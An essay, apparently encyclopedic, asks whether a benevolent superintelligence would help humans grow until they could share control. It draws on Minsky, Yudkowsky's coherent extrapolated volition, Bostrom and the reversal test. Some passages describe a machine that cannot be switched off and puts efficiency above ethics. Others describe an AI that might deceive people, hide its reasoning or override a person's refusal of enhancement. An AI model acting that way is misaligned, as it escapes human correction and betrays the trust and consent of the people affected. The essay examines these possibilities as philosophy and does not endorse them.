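# Would a benevolent superintelligence help humans grow until they could share control?

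## The question and its terms

A benevolent superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that is far more capable than any human and cares about people. In much of the writing on the subject, it is the happy ending, in which the builders got the AI's values right and it now runs the economy, the laboratories, the planet's defences and most other things that shape human lives. Such an AI could keep people as they are, healthy and provided for, or it could help them grow through education, changes to their biology or uploading (copying a mind into a computer) until they could take a real part in steering civilization. Some writers think a good steward would have to help people grow. Others see nothing wrong with permanent inequality between people and an AI that treats them well.

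A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) writes that such systems might run hundreds of times faster than people, take in vastly more data, work with far more of it at once, and join into groups much larger and more effective than any collection of humans. On Aguirre's account, machines could replace people wholesale if they combined high ability, breadth, and the capacity to act without supervision, as people already do. An AI with that combination does not need people to carry out its plans, so its ability can turn into control. An equally capable AI that could only answer questions would have considerable influence but no direct control over anything.

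### Minsky's remark about pets

The best-known picture of life under superior machines is a sentence that Life magazine attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The article also quoted Minsky as warning that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it.

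In the article, the remark follows a passage about a computer that directs the economy or the nuclear defences and comes to rank its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky had already explained there that people could not simply switch off a system that runs a country's whole economy, because doing so would be like cutting off the country's food. The pets in the remark are therefore people who have survived a failure. Nobody planned for the machine to care about them, and it merely happens to like having them around. Later writers have applied the same picture to machines that are friendly by design. This changes the picture, because people kept by an AI that wants what is good for them can reasonably ask why it gives them only food and shelter, while Minsky's survivors can only hope that their luck lasts.

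The quotation may not be reliable. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected complaints about Darrach's article. The historian Pamela McCorduck reported that Minsky was angry enough to write a long rebuttal denying quotations in it. Two other books record him rejecting the forecast that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would arrive in three to eight years, which he called "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. He also said his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, although the article opens with an eyewitness account of the robot rolling down a corridor and pushing a block off a platform. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

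None of these reports mentions the pets sentence, so Minsky may have disowned it along with the rest or let it stand. His rebuttal would probably settle the matter, but Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. If Minsky did say it, it is also unclear how seriously he meant it. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (2026), the journalist John Horgan recalls that before he met Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him that Minsky liked to make outrageous statements and advised him not to use any that Minsky would not repeat three times.

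Minsky's views under his own name are more useful than the pets line, though less quotable. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage in which he predicted that programs that could really improve themselves would set off a rapid evolutionary process. The presence of intellectually superior beings would then change human activities and aspirations "utterly", whether or not people kept some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to". The IEEE Computer Society's short biography, *Marvin Lee Minsky*, quotes the remark about superior beings along with a sentence that the magazine's reprint omits, in which Minsky called it unreasonable to suppose that people will always be able to compete with machines "in wit or wisdom". Minsky thus separated two questions that the pets line combines: whether people hold any power over the machines,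 and what people would want to do with their lives in such company.

### Stewards, keepers and uplift

A steward is a superintelligence that holds power over people's future and cares about them for their own sake. A keeper is a superintelligence that keeps people alive, perhaps comfortably, for purposes of its own. They differ in motive, and the difference might not show for long stretches. In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) begins with his two dogs. They have good food, healthcare, toys and affection, all provided by another intelligence that designs and monitors their surroundings. Jones argues that nobody forced wolves into that life and that they came to it by lingering near campfires for warmth and scraps. An observer who saw only the dogs' comfort could not tell whether their owner loved them or had some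 use for them.

The AI's motive would become clear where its interests diverged from ours. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that preserves people much as conservationists preserve nature. Conservationists' other values influence what they save, so they campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out in obscurity. Many people would also happily alter a parasite whose larvae eat their way out of a living host, if only to make it less cruel. An AI with a similar drive might breed people without loneliness, or without music. The supplement treats even this much interest in preservation as unlikely, and concludes that flourishing human lives would probably require an AI that cares about flourishing in particular. The parasite example shows that a wish to preserve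 humans could coexist with a wish to change them, though not that an AI would change them, since we don't know what it would prefer. This possibility will matter when the proposed change is an improvement.

Some familiar scenarios are hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* summarizes futures by the physicist Max Tegmark in a line or two each. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society by strict rules, and most people think this is good. A steward could rule like that, but so could a keeper that prefers a quiet population. The "protector god" maximizes human happiness, intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Preserving that feeling looks like care, but people who do not know they have a ruler cannot ask to share control. The "gatekeeper"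 has the single goal of preventing a second superintelligence with as little interference as possible. Human-machine cyborgs exist in its world, but technological progress has stopped for good. A person who grew far enough would presumably count as a second superintelligence, so even a ruler that interferes this little would have to limit human growth.

Cognitive uplift is a lasting increase in a person's ability to think, learn and judge, whether by education, biology, implants or uploading. Teaching a pupil algebra counts as uplift, but doing his homework for him does not, because it leaves him no more able than before. AI safety researchers also use "uplift" in a different sense, for the help a model might give a would-be attacker, for instance in making a biological weapon.

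Jones gives a small present-day example of the difference between looking after people and adding to what they can do. Many systems for older people living at home use sensors to track movement, detect falls and trigger outside help. His team at Swansea University worked with older adults to build one that returned the data to the residents as heat maps, physical objects and AI-written stories, so that they could reflect on how they lived. This falls far short of cognitive uplift, but it leaves residents to interpret the data about their own lives.

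### Three things that sharing control could mean

People who hope to share control with an AI may want different things, not all of which require anyone to become smarter. Capability parity means having mental abilities equal to the AI's. Threshold competence means being able to understand and check the decisions that matter, even if one's abilities don't match the AI's. Shared authority means having a real say in decisions, including the power to refuse, whatever one's abilities.

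Capability parity, threshold competence and shared authority can each exist without the others. Consider a hospital in which the surgeon stands in for the AI. An unconscious patient, a physicist as intelligent as the surgeon, has capability parity. But she has never studied medicine, so she could not judge the operation even if she were awake, and she has no say in it. The theatre nurse has threshold competence. He could not perform the operation, but he can read the scan and notice that the surgeon is about to open the wrong knee. If the hospital is badly run, the surgeon can ignore him. Another patient has only shared authority. He is far less intelligent than the surgeon and does not understand the medical discussion, but the operation does not take place if he refuses to sign the consent form.

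The physicist's case also applies to AI. An enhanced person who could think as fast and as well as the AI would still be unable to check its decisions if the AI withheld the data behind them, and would have no say in those decisions if the AI chose not to listen.

Shared authority also varies in scope. The patient's refusal protects only his own body, whereas the hospital's board decides which operations the hospital offers, and some of its members may have no medical training. Steering civilization is more like sitting on the board than like refusing an operation. A steward could give everyone a veto over what happens to them personally and keep all the larger decisions for itself. Jones's lecture describes a "Cat AI Life" in which people keep the power to leave and to refuse, like a cat that goes out through the flap to hunt all night. The cat has this freedom because its owner fitted a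 flap, not because it is cleverer than the dog, and the owner can lock the flap.

### What it would mean for growth to be a test

The idea that an AI's willingness to help people grow is the "test" of its stewardship can be any of three claims. They differ in logical strength, and an argument that refutes one may leave the others standing. Two of them are conditionals that run in opposite directions:

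- Necessary condition: if an AI is a good steward, it will offer people growth.
- Sufficient condition: if an AI offers people growth, it is a good steward.

If offering humans growth is necessary for benevolence, an AI that never makes the offer is not benevolent, but one that does may still not be, just as every good surgeon has a medical degree and so do some bad ones. One steward with a good reason to withhold the offer would refute the claim. An AI in its second year of rule might have offered nothing yet because it is still working out how to enlarge a human brain without damaging it. It would be odd to call that AI a keeper, so the claim also needs an account of how long a steward may wait and for what reasons.

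If helping humans grow is sufficient for benevolence, any superintelligence that offers this help is benevolent, though one that doesn't offer it might be too. A single counterexample would refute this claim, and one is easy to imagine. An AI that keeps humans the way a conservationist keeps animals might help them become smarter simply because it finds smarter humans more interesting.

The remaining claim is weaker and harder to refute: an offer is evidence, which shifts the odds without settling them. How far it shifts them follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

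odds of steward to keeper after the offer = odds before the offer × (chance that a steward would make it ÷ chance that a keeper would make it)

Suppose someone thinks the AI is equally likely to be a steward or a keeper, and that a steward would be 90% likely to make the offer and a keeper 30% likely. An offer then moves the odds from even to three to one in favour of a steward. If no offer comes, the odds move to seven to one against, because a steward had a 10% chance of not making the offer and a keeper had a 70% chance. If a keeper were also 90% likely to make the offer, the odds would stay even in either case. The offer is a necessary condition for being a steward if a steward is certain to make it, and a sufficient condition if a keeper is certain not to. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the AI must be either a steward or a keeper, when a real AI might care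 about people somewhat and about other things more.

### The main positions and what divides them

Some people think a good steward helps those in its care grow. In their view, caring for people includes caring about what they could become, so an AI should help humans develop, at a pace that suits them, until they can share control. Supporters of extrapolated volition would have the AI do what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had grown further morally, so it would help people grow only if they would want that under those conditions. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her baby. Republican political theorists object to the AI having such power at all, however kindly it uses it. They hold that people are dominated when someone else has a power to interfere with them that they cannot control, even if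 it is never used. Others think institutions could let people keep real authority over an AI they will never equal, as voters and boards do over experts. Some think even a good steward should delay or refuse certain enhancements to keep everyone safe.

Some people accept permanent inequality. *If you’re not supposed to end up as a pet*, a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers a case in which people can build AIs that care enough to keep humans as pets but don't know how to build ones that care more. The commenter does not see how human values rule this arrangement out. One theory of value the comment discusses is Yudkowsky's, on which evolution left people with many separate desires. No ancestor was ever an AI's pet, so people could dislike the condition only by extension from life under much more powerful humans. That is a large concession, because many ancestors did live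 under such people, and resentment of a human master might well carry over to a machine. At the end of Darrach's article, the computer-memory researcher Ross Quillian takes a more radical position. He hopes that people and machines will collaborate, but his own loyalty is to intelligent life in whatever medium it arises, and on that view it matters little whether humans share control.

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no amount of information would settle it. Much of it depends on questions that have better and worse answers. Could people catch up with an AI that keeps improving itself, or would threshold competence be the most they could reach? After a large enough enhancement, would someone still be the person who agreed to it? A steward might have good reasons to make people wait, but a keeper could give the same reasons, and people who cannot yet follow the AI's thinking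 would have to judge which one they were dealing with. The offer itself raises a similar problem from signalling theory, the study of how one party can credibly show another what it is like. If a keeper could easily make the offer, people would learn very little from it.

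## The case for helping people grow until they share control

A steward could cure every disease and end poverty without making anyone more capable. Anyone who expects it to help people grow too needs to explain what people would lack without that growth. Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Amputation of Destiny* that they would lack a future of their own making. His essay is about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels where superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and population centres.

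### A destiny of one's own

Yudkowsky complains that the Culture's citizens, though healthy, rich and free, have nothing important to do. A citizen who wants something asks a Mind how to get it, and the Mind obliges instead of telling him to work it out. The citizens play very complicated games, but the games have no lasting consequences. They live for about four hundred years without growing any cleverer and then choose to die. Yudkowsky suspects that their lack of growth and their choice to die are connected.

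The Culture tries to cure the feeling of uselessness by interfering in less advanced civilizations to improve them. Yudkowsky thinks this fails for two reasons. Rescuing people cannot give life a lasting meaning, because a rescuer may run out of people to rescue. The Minds could also do the rescuing better and faster, so humans are given a role in it to make them feel needed.

Yudkowsky blames the Minds for this, and illustrates the point with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help to overthrow a witch, but the lion Aslan musters the armies and defeats her, and he would have managed without them. Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer to have the Culture's technology, lifespan, wealth and freedom without the Minds. Anyone who objects that the wealth depends on the Minds has conceded, in his view, that the Minds are a drawback people accept to get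 the wealth. He thinks the harm comes from having the Minds act in the same society as everyone else, because they become the main characters in everyone else's story. He does not mind greater minds existing elsewhere, and believes the universe is large enough to hold plenty of them already.

Yudkowsky's remedy is for people to grow into Minds themselves, "at some eudaimonic rate of intelligence increase", and then to decide what sort of galaxy to create and who should live in it. A eudaimonic rate, from the Greek for flourishing, is one that is good for the person growing. The essay gives no figure, but the rate is presumably well below the fastest possible, since, as one reader pointed out, someone who becomes a Mind at once loses the thousand years of human life that would have led there. People born later could start out as powerful Minds, or have a different emotional makeup that keeps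 them from feeling overshadowed. Yudkowsky was concerned about the people already alive, whom he put at six billion, because they had not agreed to step aside.

### Why the first superintelligence should feel nothing

Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence would probably come before any of this growth, and he wanted it to have no subjective experience because creating a new kind of sentient mind cannot be undone. The existence of a sentient superintelligence might also mean that humanity had already handed over to a successor, and he did not think he had the authority to decide that for everyone else. He also thought the plan was feasible. An AI that models people in great detail might create models that are themselves sentient, so its builders would need a test to identify computations that are definitely not people. He thought, with some hesitation, that building one powerful AI without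 experience would be easier than devising that test. He left open whether the AI should later make itself sentient or create sentient Minds.

Such an AI could still be a steward, if caring about people means having their good among its goals. Because it has no feelings, it wouldn't compete with people for the part of main character, but that alone wouldn't give them anything to do. If Aslan were a machine without feelings, the children would still just be following his lead. The AI would also have to hold back and leave people problems that it could solve in a moment, which is a strange thing to ask when the problem is a child's cancer. Yudkowsky's remarks on rescue suggest that an AI should save people from disaster as fast as it can and hold back only after that.

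The economist Robin Hanson complained in the comments that the essay stated Yudkowsky's intuitions without arguing for them. Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what an argument about ultimate preferences could contain besides cases that bring them out. Some readers did not share his preference. One wrote that he would never be the main character anyway and did not care, as long as the story continued. Another observed that people want responsibility for their ultimate goals but call a plumber when the tap breaks. This second objection is more troublesome because someone can agree that people should choose the ends and still question why they must also be able to do the work.

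A reader called Zubon immediately pointed out a problem with the eudaimonic rate. Among six billion people, somebody's preferred rate will be "really really fast", and that person will become the main character long before the rest. Even small differences in rate compound. If ability could be measured by a single number, and two people started level and grew by 2% and 3% a year, the faster one would be about 2.7 times as able after a century and about 130 times as able after five centuries.

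Yudkowsky answered that whoever is in overall charge could fence off people who grow too fast, or slow their subjective time until everyone's abilities rise together by the outside clock. In the example, the faster grower would live through about eight months for every year outside, and would still improve by 3% per year of her own experience. Slowing subjective time in this way presumably requires a mind that runs on a computer. Both remedies need a ruler strong enough to impose them, so people would grow under an authority they did not yet share.

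### Growth for its own sake

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) gives reasons for human growth that do not depend on what other beings exist. He calls a being posthuman if its healthspan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive it could be very good to become posthuman. He sets aside whether this is feasible, how risky it would be and how it would affect society.

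Bostrom's argument about cognition starts with people who already have a lot of it, who seem at least as keen as others to improve. That might only be because the very best get money and esteem, so he imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, instruments and paints. He expects that the most gifted would still work at least as hard on their gifts as the others. Extra ability does not seem to lose value the way money does for a millionaire, to whom a hundred dollars means much less than to a pauper. It would be odd if the value of ability ran out exactly at the top of the present human range.

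There is little evidence for this. Bostrom relies on anecdotes and his own observation, and he admits in a footnote that gifted people may have become gifted because they cared more to begin with. If so, we can learn little from their enthusiasm about what ability is worth.

Bostrom also compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage who has seen plains, lakes and forests from the ridge suggests that so much land probably holds something valuable. It probably holds swamps as well, and Bostrom says that some posthuman lives would be wretched. In another piece, he wonders what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they were still alive and healthy, and allows that they might have turned into old grumps who talk only about their youth.

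Even a good posthuman life might not benefit a particular person if he could not live it as himself. Bostrom thinks the case that a person survives such changes is strongest when they are gradual, he freely chooses each step, and he keeps his old memories, relationships and abilities. Growth at a eudaimonic rate fits these conditions better than a sudden leap does. Bostrom mainly compares it to growing up. An adult is vastly more capable than the infant she used to be, and nobody thinks growing up was bad for her. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2007), a future being likewise tells present readers that they will need new capacities to "live and play on my level".

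### Growth without control, and control without growth

The prisoners in Bostrom's example keep growing but control nothing. If growth is good for its own sake, as he argues, a superintelligent steward could give people all of that good while making every important decision itself. Yudkowsky also wants people to decide what becomes of the galaxy.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that LessWrong readers were citing by September 2025, describes a future in which people live well but have almost no power. It argues that an AI with only a slight regard for humanity could still treat it very well, because health, safety and good institutions would take few of a superintelligence's resources. Its scarce resource would be matter, since a given amount can support only so much computation. If the AIs took nearly all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach, people could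 still flourish on what was left, but they would never have the resources to grow to the level of the strongest AIs. Whoever allocates the matter limits how far people can grow, so growth depends on control as much as the reverse.

By contrast, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* calls containment of the AI necessary. It promises that AI will make people collectively "the best version of ourselves", mostly through better healthcare, more wealth, new energy sources and new inventions. People would keep control by containing the AI, without their own minds having to change.

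Control of this kind may not be worth much if people cannot use it well. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. Ants in command of a human civilization might ask for more sugar and fewer anteaters, but they could not ask for a vaccine or a constitution because they would not know that such things exist. This is a good reason to grow in order to use control well, but it supports threshold competence more than capability parity. The ants would need to understand what a vaccine is for, but they could leave making it to someone else.

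Recent work keeps a milder form of Yudkowsky's idea that people should become wiser before they decide. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough, because a future in which humanity survives could still fall far short of what is possible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, from the same series, recommends keeping options open and using AI to improve humanity's decision-making. But better advice could improve decisions without any lasting change in how people think. Stronger versions of the older hope have become rarer. *Positive visions for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that such visions shrank as AI drew nearer, partly because many safety researchers turned to preventing extinction and people in policy did not want to look weird.

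### The case against enhancement

Michael Sandel's essay *The Case against Perfection* (Atlantic Monthly, 2004) is the usual reference for the objection from giftedness. On this view, much of what matters in life is unchosen, including people's talents and their children's, and someone who sets out to redesign those talents is no longer open to what life gives. Parents who could specify a child might also find it harder to accept the one they had. Bostrom, who is not certain that Sandel means it this way, treats the objection as one about what the wish for enhancement expresses, and replies that he makes no claim about that. A craving for more ability could be a fault of character and still be a craving for something good. This reply defends Bostrom's thesis but doesn't refute Sandel's point, which seems to count more against a civilization that makes growth everyone's purpose than against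 one person who accepts one treatment.

Other critics hold that what is good for a creature depends on its kind, so becoming posthuman would do a human no good, just as becoming a rhododendron would do a clover no good. Bostrom answers that people, unlike plants, literally have interests, and that the roles people now fill don't fix those interests. A human needs sleep, for example, but that is no reason to refuse a change that would remove the need.

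Another worry is that a gain everyone shares would benefit no one. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, quote the social scientist Kean Birch, who wrote that if all parents chose intelligent children, no child would benefit over any other. That is true of competitive goods such as places at Oxford, but someone who becomes able to understand a proof benefits even if everyone else can understand it too. The objection is also weaker where people are trying to keep up with an AI, because a shared gain would still narrow the gap. In *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, Birch (2008) replies to Bostrom and Ord and describes opponents of enhancement as doubting that new technologies will solve inequality and injustice. A steward that helped everyone grow might leave inequality and injustice unchanged.

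Disliking such futures doesn't show that they would be bad. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines Benjamin Franklin in the early twenty-first century, agreeing that life has improved but still feeling amazed, disgusted and frightened. A future could frighten us because it is better. But Yudkowsky adds that only a few discomforts come from improvement, so fright doesn't show that a future is good either.

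### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to test whether opposition to enhancement rests on status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. One of their examples of this bias is a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers. The first group had reliable service, and the second had much less reliable service at lower rates. When offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of the first group and about 58% of the second chose what they already had. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

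The test applies to any quantity that could go up or down. Someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall must also say whether lowering it would be bad. Most people will say it would. Anyone who holds both views is claiming that human intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Few points on a long scale are like that, so they need to explain why this one is. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect bias.

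Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations for why our current level of intelligence might be best. Evolution may have found the best value, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. But a larger brain once required more food and made birth more dangerous, and these problems are much smaller now. The transition may be too difficult, as with the United States and the metric system, though the benefits would outlast the disruption. The results may be too risky, but there may also be unexpected gains, just as an *Australopithecus* considering a bigger brain could not have foreseen literature. Finally, perhaps we owe benefits only to people who will exist anyway. Those people would still think it foolish to eat lead paint, which suggests that intelligence matters to them.

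A second version of the test starts with poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy can raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and people should surely take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and everyone is about to become cleverer than they ever were. Hardly anyone would put the poison back to prevent this. The result is the same as if people had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that enhancement would have been good in that case too.

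The test is weakest for very large changes, such as growth towards an AI's level. According to a footnote in the paper that proposes it, the test gives a less definite verdict on such changes because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. For example, someone can think that a room at 20 degrees would be worse at 0 and at 40 without being biased towards its current temperature. A supporter of growth could apply the test again after each small increase, but a loss too small to notice at any one step, such as a growing distance from old friends, might be large by the end.

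The test also deals only with consequences, so it cannot answer those who, like Sandel, object to the striving itself. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) argues that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they think. Agar and Monro also take up the challenge in *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) and oppose using genetic technology to enhance cognition.

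Bostrom and Ord's test is weaker still in a world with a steward. They count on cleverer people to cure diseases, relieve poverty and spot threats that nobody yet understands, but a capable steward would do all of this anyway. The remaining reasons to make people cleverer are that understanding is valuable to the person who has it and that it may help her gain a say in the future.

### People who decline

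Some people would refuse to grow, and Bostrom thinks a few of them would be right. His example is Mr Bloggs, whose deepest commitment is to a wife who very much wants him to stay human. Becoming posthuman might make Bloggs healthier and wiser but still be bad for him on balance. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes transhumanists as wanting enhancements to be widely available and people to have broad discretion over which to use. Bloggs could therefore refuse, but he would face problems once his neighbours enhanced themselves.

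If a greater mind on the same playing field takes away a person's destiny, it can hardly matter to Bloggs whether that mind began as a computer or as the woman next door. Slowing her growth will not help, because he is not growing at all, so she would have to stop completely to stay level with him. Changing his emotions so that he no longer feels overshadowed would be the sort of alteration he turned down. It might work better for him to live among others who had declined, in a place where nobody much cleverer interfered and he could make a life by his own strength. But people outside it would still decide how to fill the galaxy.

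They would have to share authority with Bloggs to give him a part in that decision. He might not understand everything he was voting on, though he would need to understand less to veto what happens to his own community than to vote on distant stars. If the arrangement worked for Bloggs among his enhanced neighbours, it might also have worked for all of them under the AI before anyone was enhanced. People would then have reason to grow so that they could judge well, or because growing is good in itself, but they would not need to grow to have a say.

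## Extrapolated volition and whether it calls for human growth

Mr Bloggs knows what he is turning down and why, but other people who refuse to grow may know much less. A steward might wonder whether they would still refuse if they understood the offer. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, the wishes people would have if they had grown wiser. It leaves unclear whether actual people would ever grow in this way.

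### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to ask for box A, from his volition, which is what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him.

A helper could do better by telling Fred where the diamond is, letting him look inside the boxes, handing him box B, or quietly moving the diamond into box A. The helper could also let him make the mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time. If the helper moves the diamond, Fred gets what he wanted but goes on trusting a bad guess. He may learn something if the helper lets him fail, but then he gets no diamond. Even in this simple case, serving someone's volition and helping him grow can require different actions.

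Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what his volition implies about how to program one. Fred would need years of education to answer, and perhaps a better brain. His answer would depend on how those years happened to go, and the present Fred might not recognize the person he had become. But some of his present wishes already apply. Although he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

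### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, usually shortened to CEV, in a string of phrases that he calls poetic. He explains each of them:

- "Knew more": Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- "Thought faster": this covers thinking better too. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, find a simpler way.
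- "Were more the people we wished we were": Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so it is not part of his volition.
- "Had grown up farther together": people change one another, so the AI should not work out what each would become alone in a padded cell.
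- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if the future turns on decisions that humanity has not yet made, the AI leaves the options open and waits.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": strength counts as well as numbers, so a muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": people's wishes also settle which of their desires should count.
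- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Yudkowsky later became more cautious about when to use CEV. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry that restates the proposal, calls it unsuitable for the first advanced AI. The entry's short definition supposes that people know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments at its speed, and understand and control themselves better, but it leaves out growing up together.

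### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI could be wrong about what people would want, or right in a way that nobody alive could accept. Yudkowsky therefore suggested three rough measures of how far to rely on an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with a short-distance wish once he heard the explanation, would need long education and argument before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

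Distance and spread should weaken the case for doing something much faster than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. It should also take less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one.

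Within two days of writing this rule, Yudkowsky stopped treating it as a central part of the proposal. He decided that he had conflated two things with different purposes, the initial dynamic and a "Nice Place to Live." The initial dynamic is the procedure the AI starts with, which is meant to find out what people want, including what they would like to replace it with. A Nice Place to Live is a world they might then choose, perhaps one with a few background rules that anyone could learn. He moved the rule about "stop" and "do this" to the second category. It could appear in the initial dynamic only if it did not make later improvements too difficult.

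### Simulated growth and actual growth

The phrase "had grown up farther together" describes hypothetical growth that need never happen. A doctor with an unconscious patient tries to work out what the patient would say if awake, and can act on the answer without waking the patient. Similarly, an AI could calculate what humans would want if they had grown, and do it while leaving the actual humans as they were.

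In Yudkowsky's account of extrapolated volition, the AI estimates what you would think if someone inserted new knowledge into your mind, had you reflect for a year and let you grow up for fifty more. He hoped the AI could do this without models so detailed that they were themselves people, in which case nobody would live through those fifty years.

Yet Yudkowsky clearly expected real growth to follow. CEV gives some weight to a person's present decision, but can override it if her future self would predictably be horrified by it. He thought that once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, their direct votes could take over without any special rule. A reader, Samantha Atkins, asked why humanity should not improve itself instead of accepting a solution from outside. He replied that the best plan he could imagine was to live under CEV for a while, as "a breathing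 space to grow up". He guessed that people would want emergency first aid from it, but would not want it to do humanity's work or decide their futures.

These passages describe what would happen if people grew, but they do not require the AI to help them grow. If people never became wise enough, direct voting would never begin, and the procedure would still be working as designed. The switch to direct voting also makes people's authority depend on reaching something like a threshold of competence.

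Yudkowsky counts it as an advantage of extrapolated volition that humanity never turns its destiny over to "an external god". But this is true only if an AI's estimate of our mature wishes counts as our own decision. People who never matured would live under decisions they had not made and could not understand, which would look to them much like the decisions of a god. The clause about convergence is a better reason to expect real growth. Some choices are unpredictable because nobody has made them yet, so the AI has to wait for actual people to make them. It would be odd for the AI to wait without helping them choose well.

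In the passage on infants, Yudkowsky considered compulsory growth while explaining why he would not start by giving each individual their own extrapolated wish. A six-month-old has no ambition to become an adult, so an AI that followed only the infant's psychology might produce a kind of super-infant. Humanity might instead agree on a range of acceptable minds and require any mind outside it to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, might have to reach eighteen before deciding where to go next. Yudkowsky presented this as one possibility and said a later civilization might let infants go their own way. The precedent is uncomfortable because sufficiently mature extrapolated selves might also place today's adults outside the acceptable range.

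### A refusal

Suppose Ruth, a retired bus driver, turns down a treatment that would greatly improve her memory and reasoning. The AI predicts that an extrapolated Ruth would want it. What the AI should do depends first on why Ruth and her extrapolated self disagree.

If Ruth wrongly believes that the treatment causes strokes, the distance is short, as it was for Fred, and the AI can simply tell her that it doesn't. If she would agree to it only after years of study, the distance is medium, and the case for treating her is weaker. If only a mind that had already taken the treatment could see the point of it, the distance is long. A long-distance "do this" has very little force under the 2004 rule, so the AI should not treat her. It might still stop other people from destroying the treatment, as with the cheesecakes, so that she could change her mind.

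The same rule can hold back someone who wants to grow. If Ruth's neighbour asks for the treatment but his distant self would predictably regret it, that regret counts as a "stop" and carries much more weight than approval would. Under this rule, extrapolated selves can block growth more easily than they can push people into it.

This depends on telling a "stop" from a "do this". If Ruth's refusal means she will die in ten years when she could have lived for thousands, her extrapolated self might well say "stop refusing". Yudkowsky's test of how narrow a range of futures the AI is aiming at or avoiding helps somewhat, but people can describe the ranges in different ways. Overriding Ruth's refusal could be described as keeping her alive, which leaves more futures open to her, or as turning her into a particular kind of mind, which closes some off.

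Ruth is also one person among billions, and CEV acts on what humanity's volitions agree on. If nearly all of them agreed that minds like hers should mature, her own volition might not protect her. Yudkowsky's examples of outcomes that might shock people today include everyone being uploaded "whether they like it or not". Ruth cannot rely on the rule about distance either, since the initial dynamic might not contain it and its successor could drop it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome, but that person would be judging a whole future, and Ruth's case would be a small part of it.

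The AI might also hide what it was doing. Yudkowsky guessed that people would be worse off if CEV argued with them or showed them its reasoning, because they would consult it instead of developing their own philosophies. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, notes that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approved. The paper proposes fixed requirements, including honesty, that no extrapolated wish could override. These would stop the AI from giving Ruth the treatment and telling her it was a vitamin, but they would not settle whether she should have the treatment.

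### Can an idealized self speak for the actual one?

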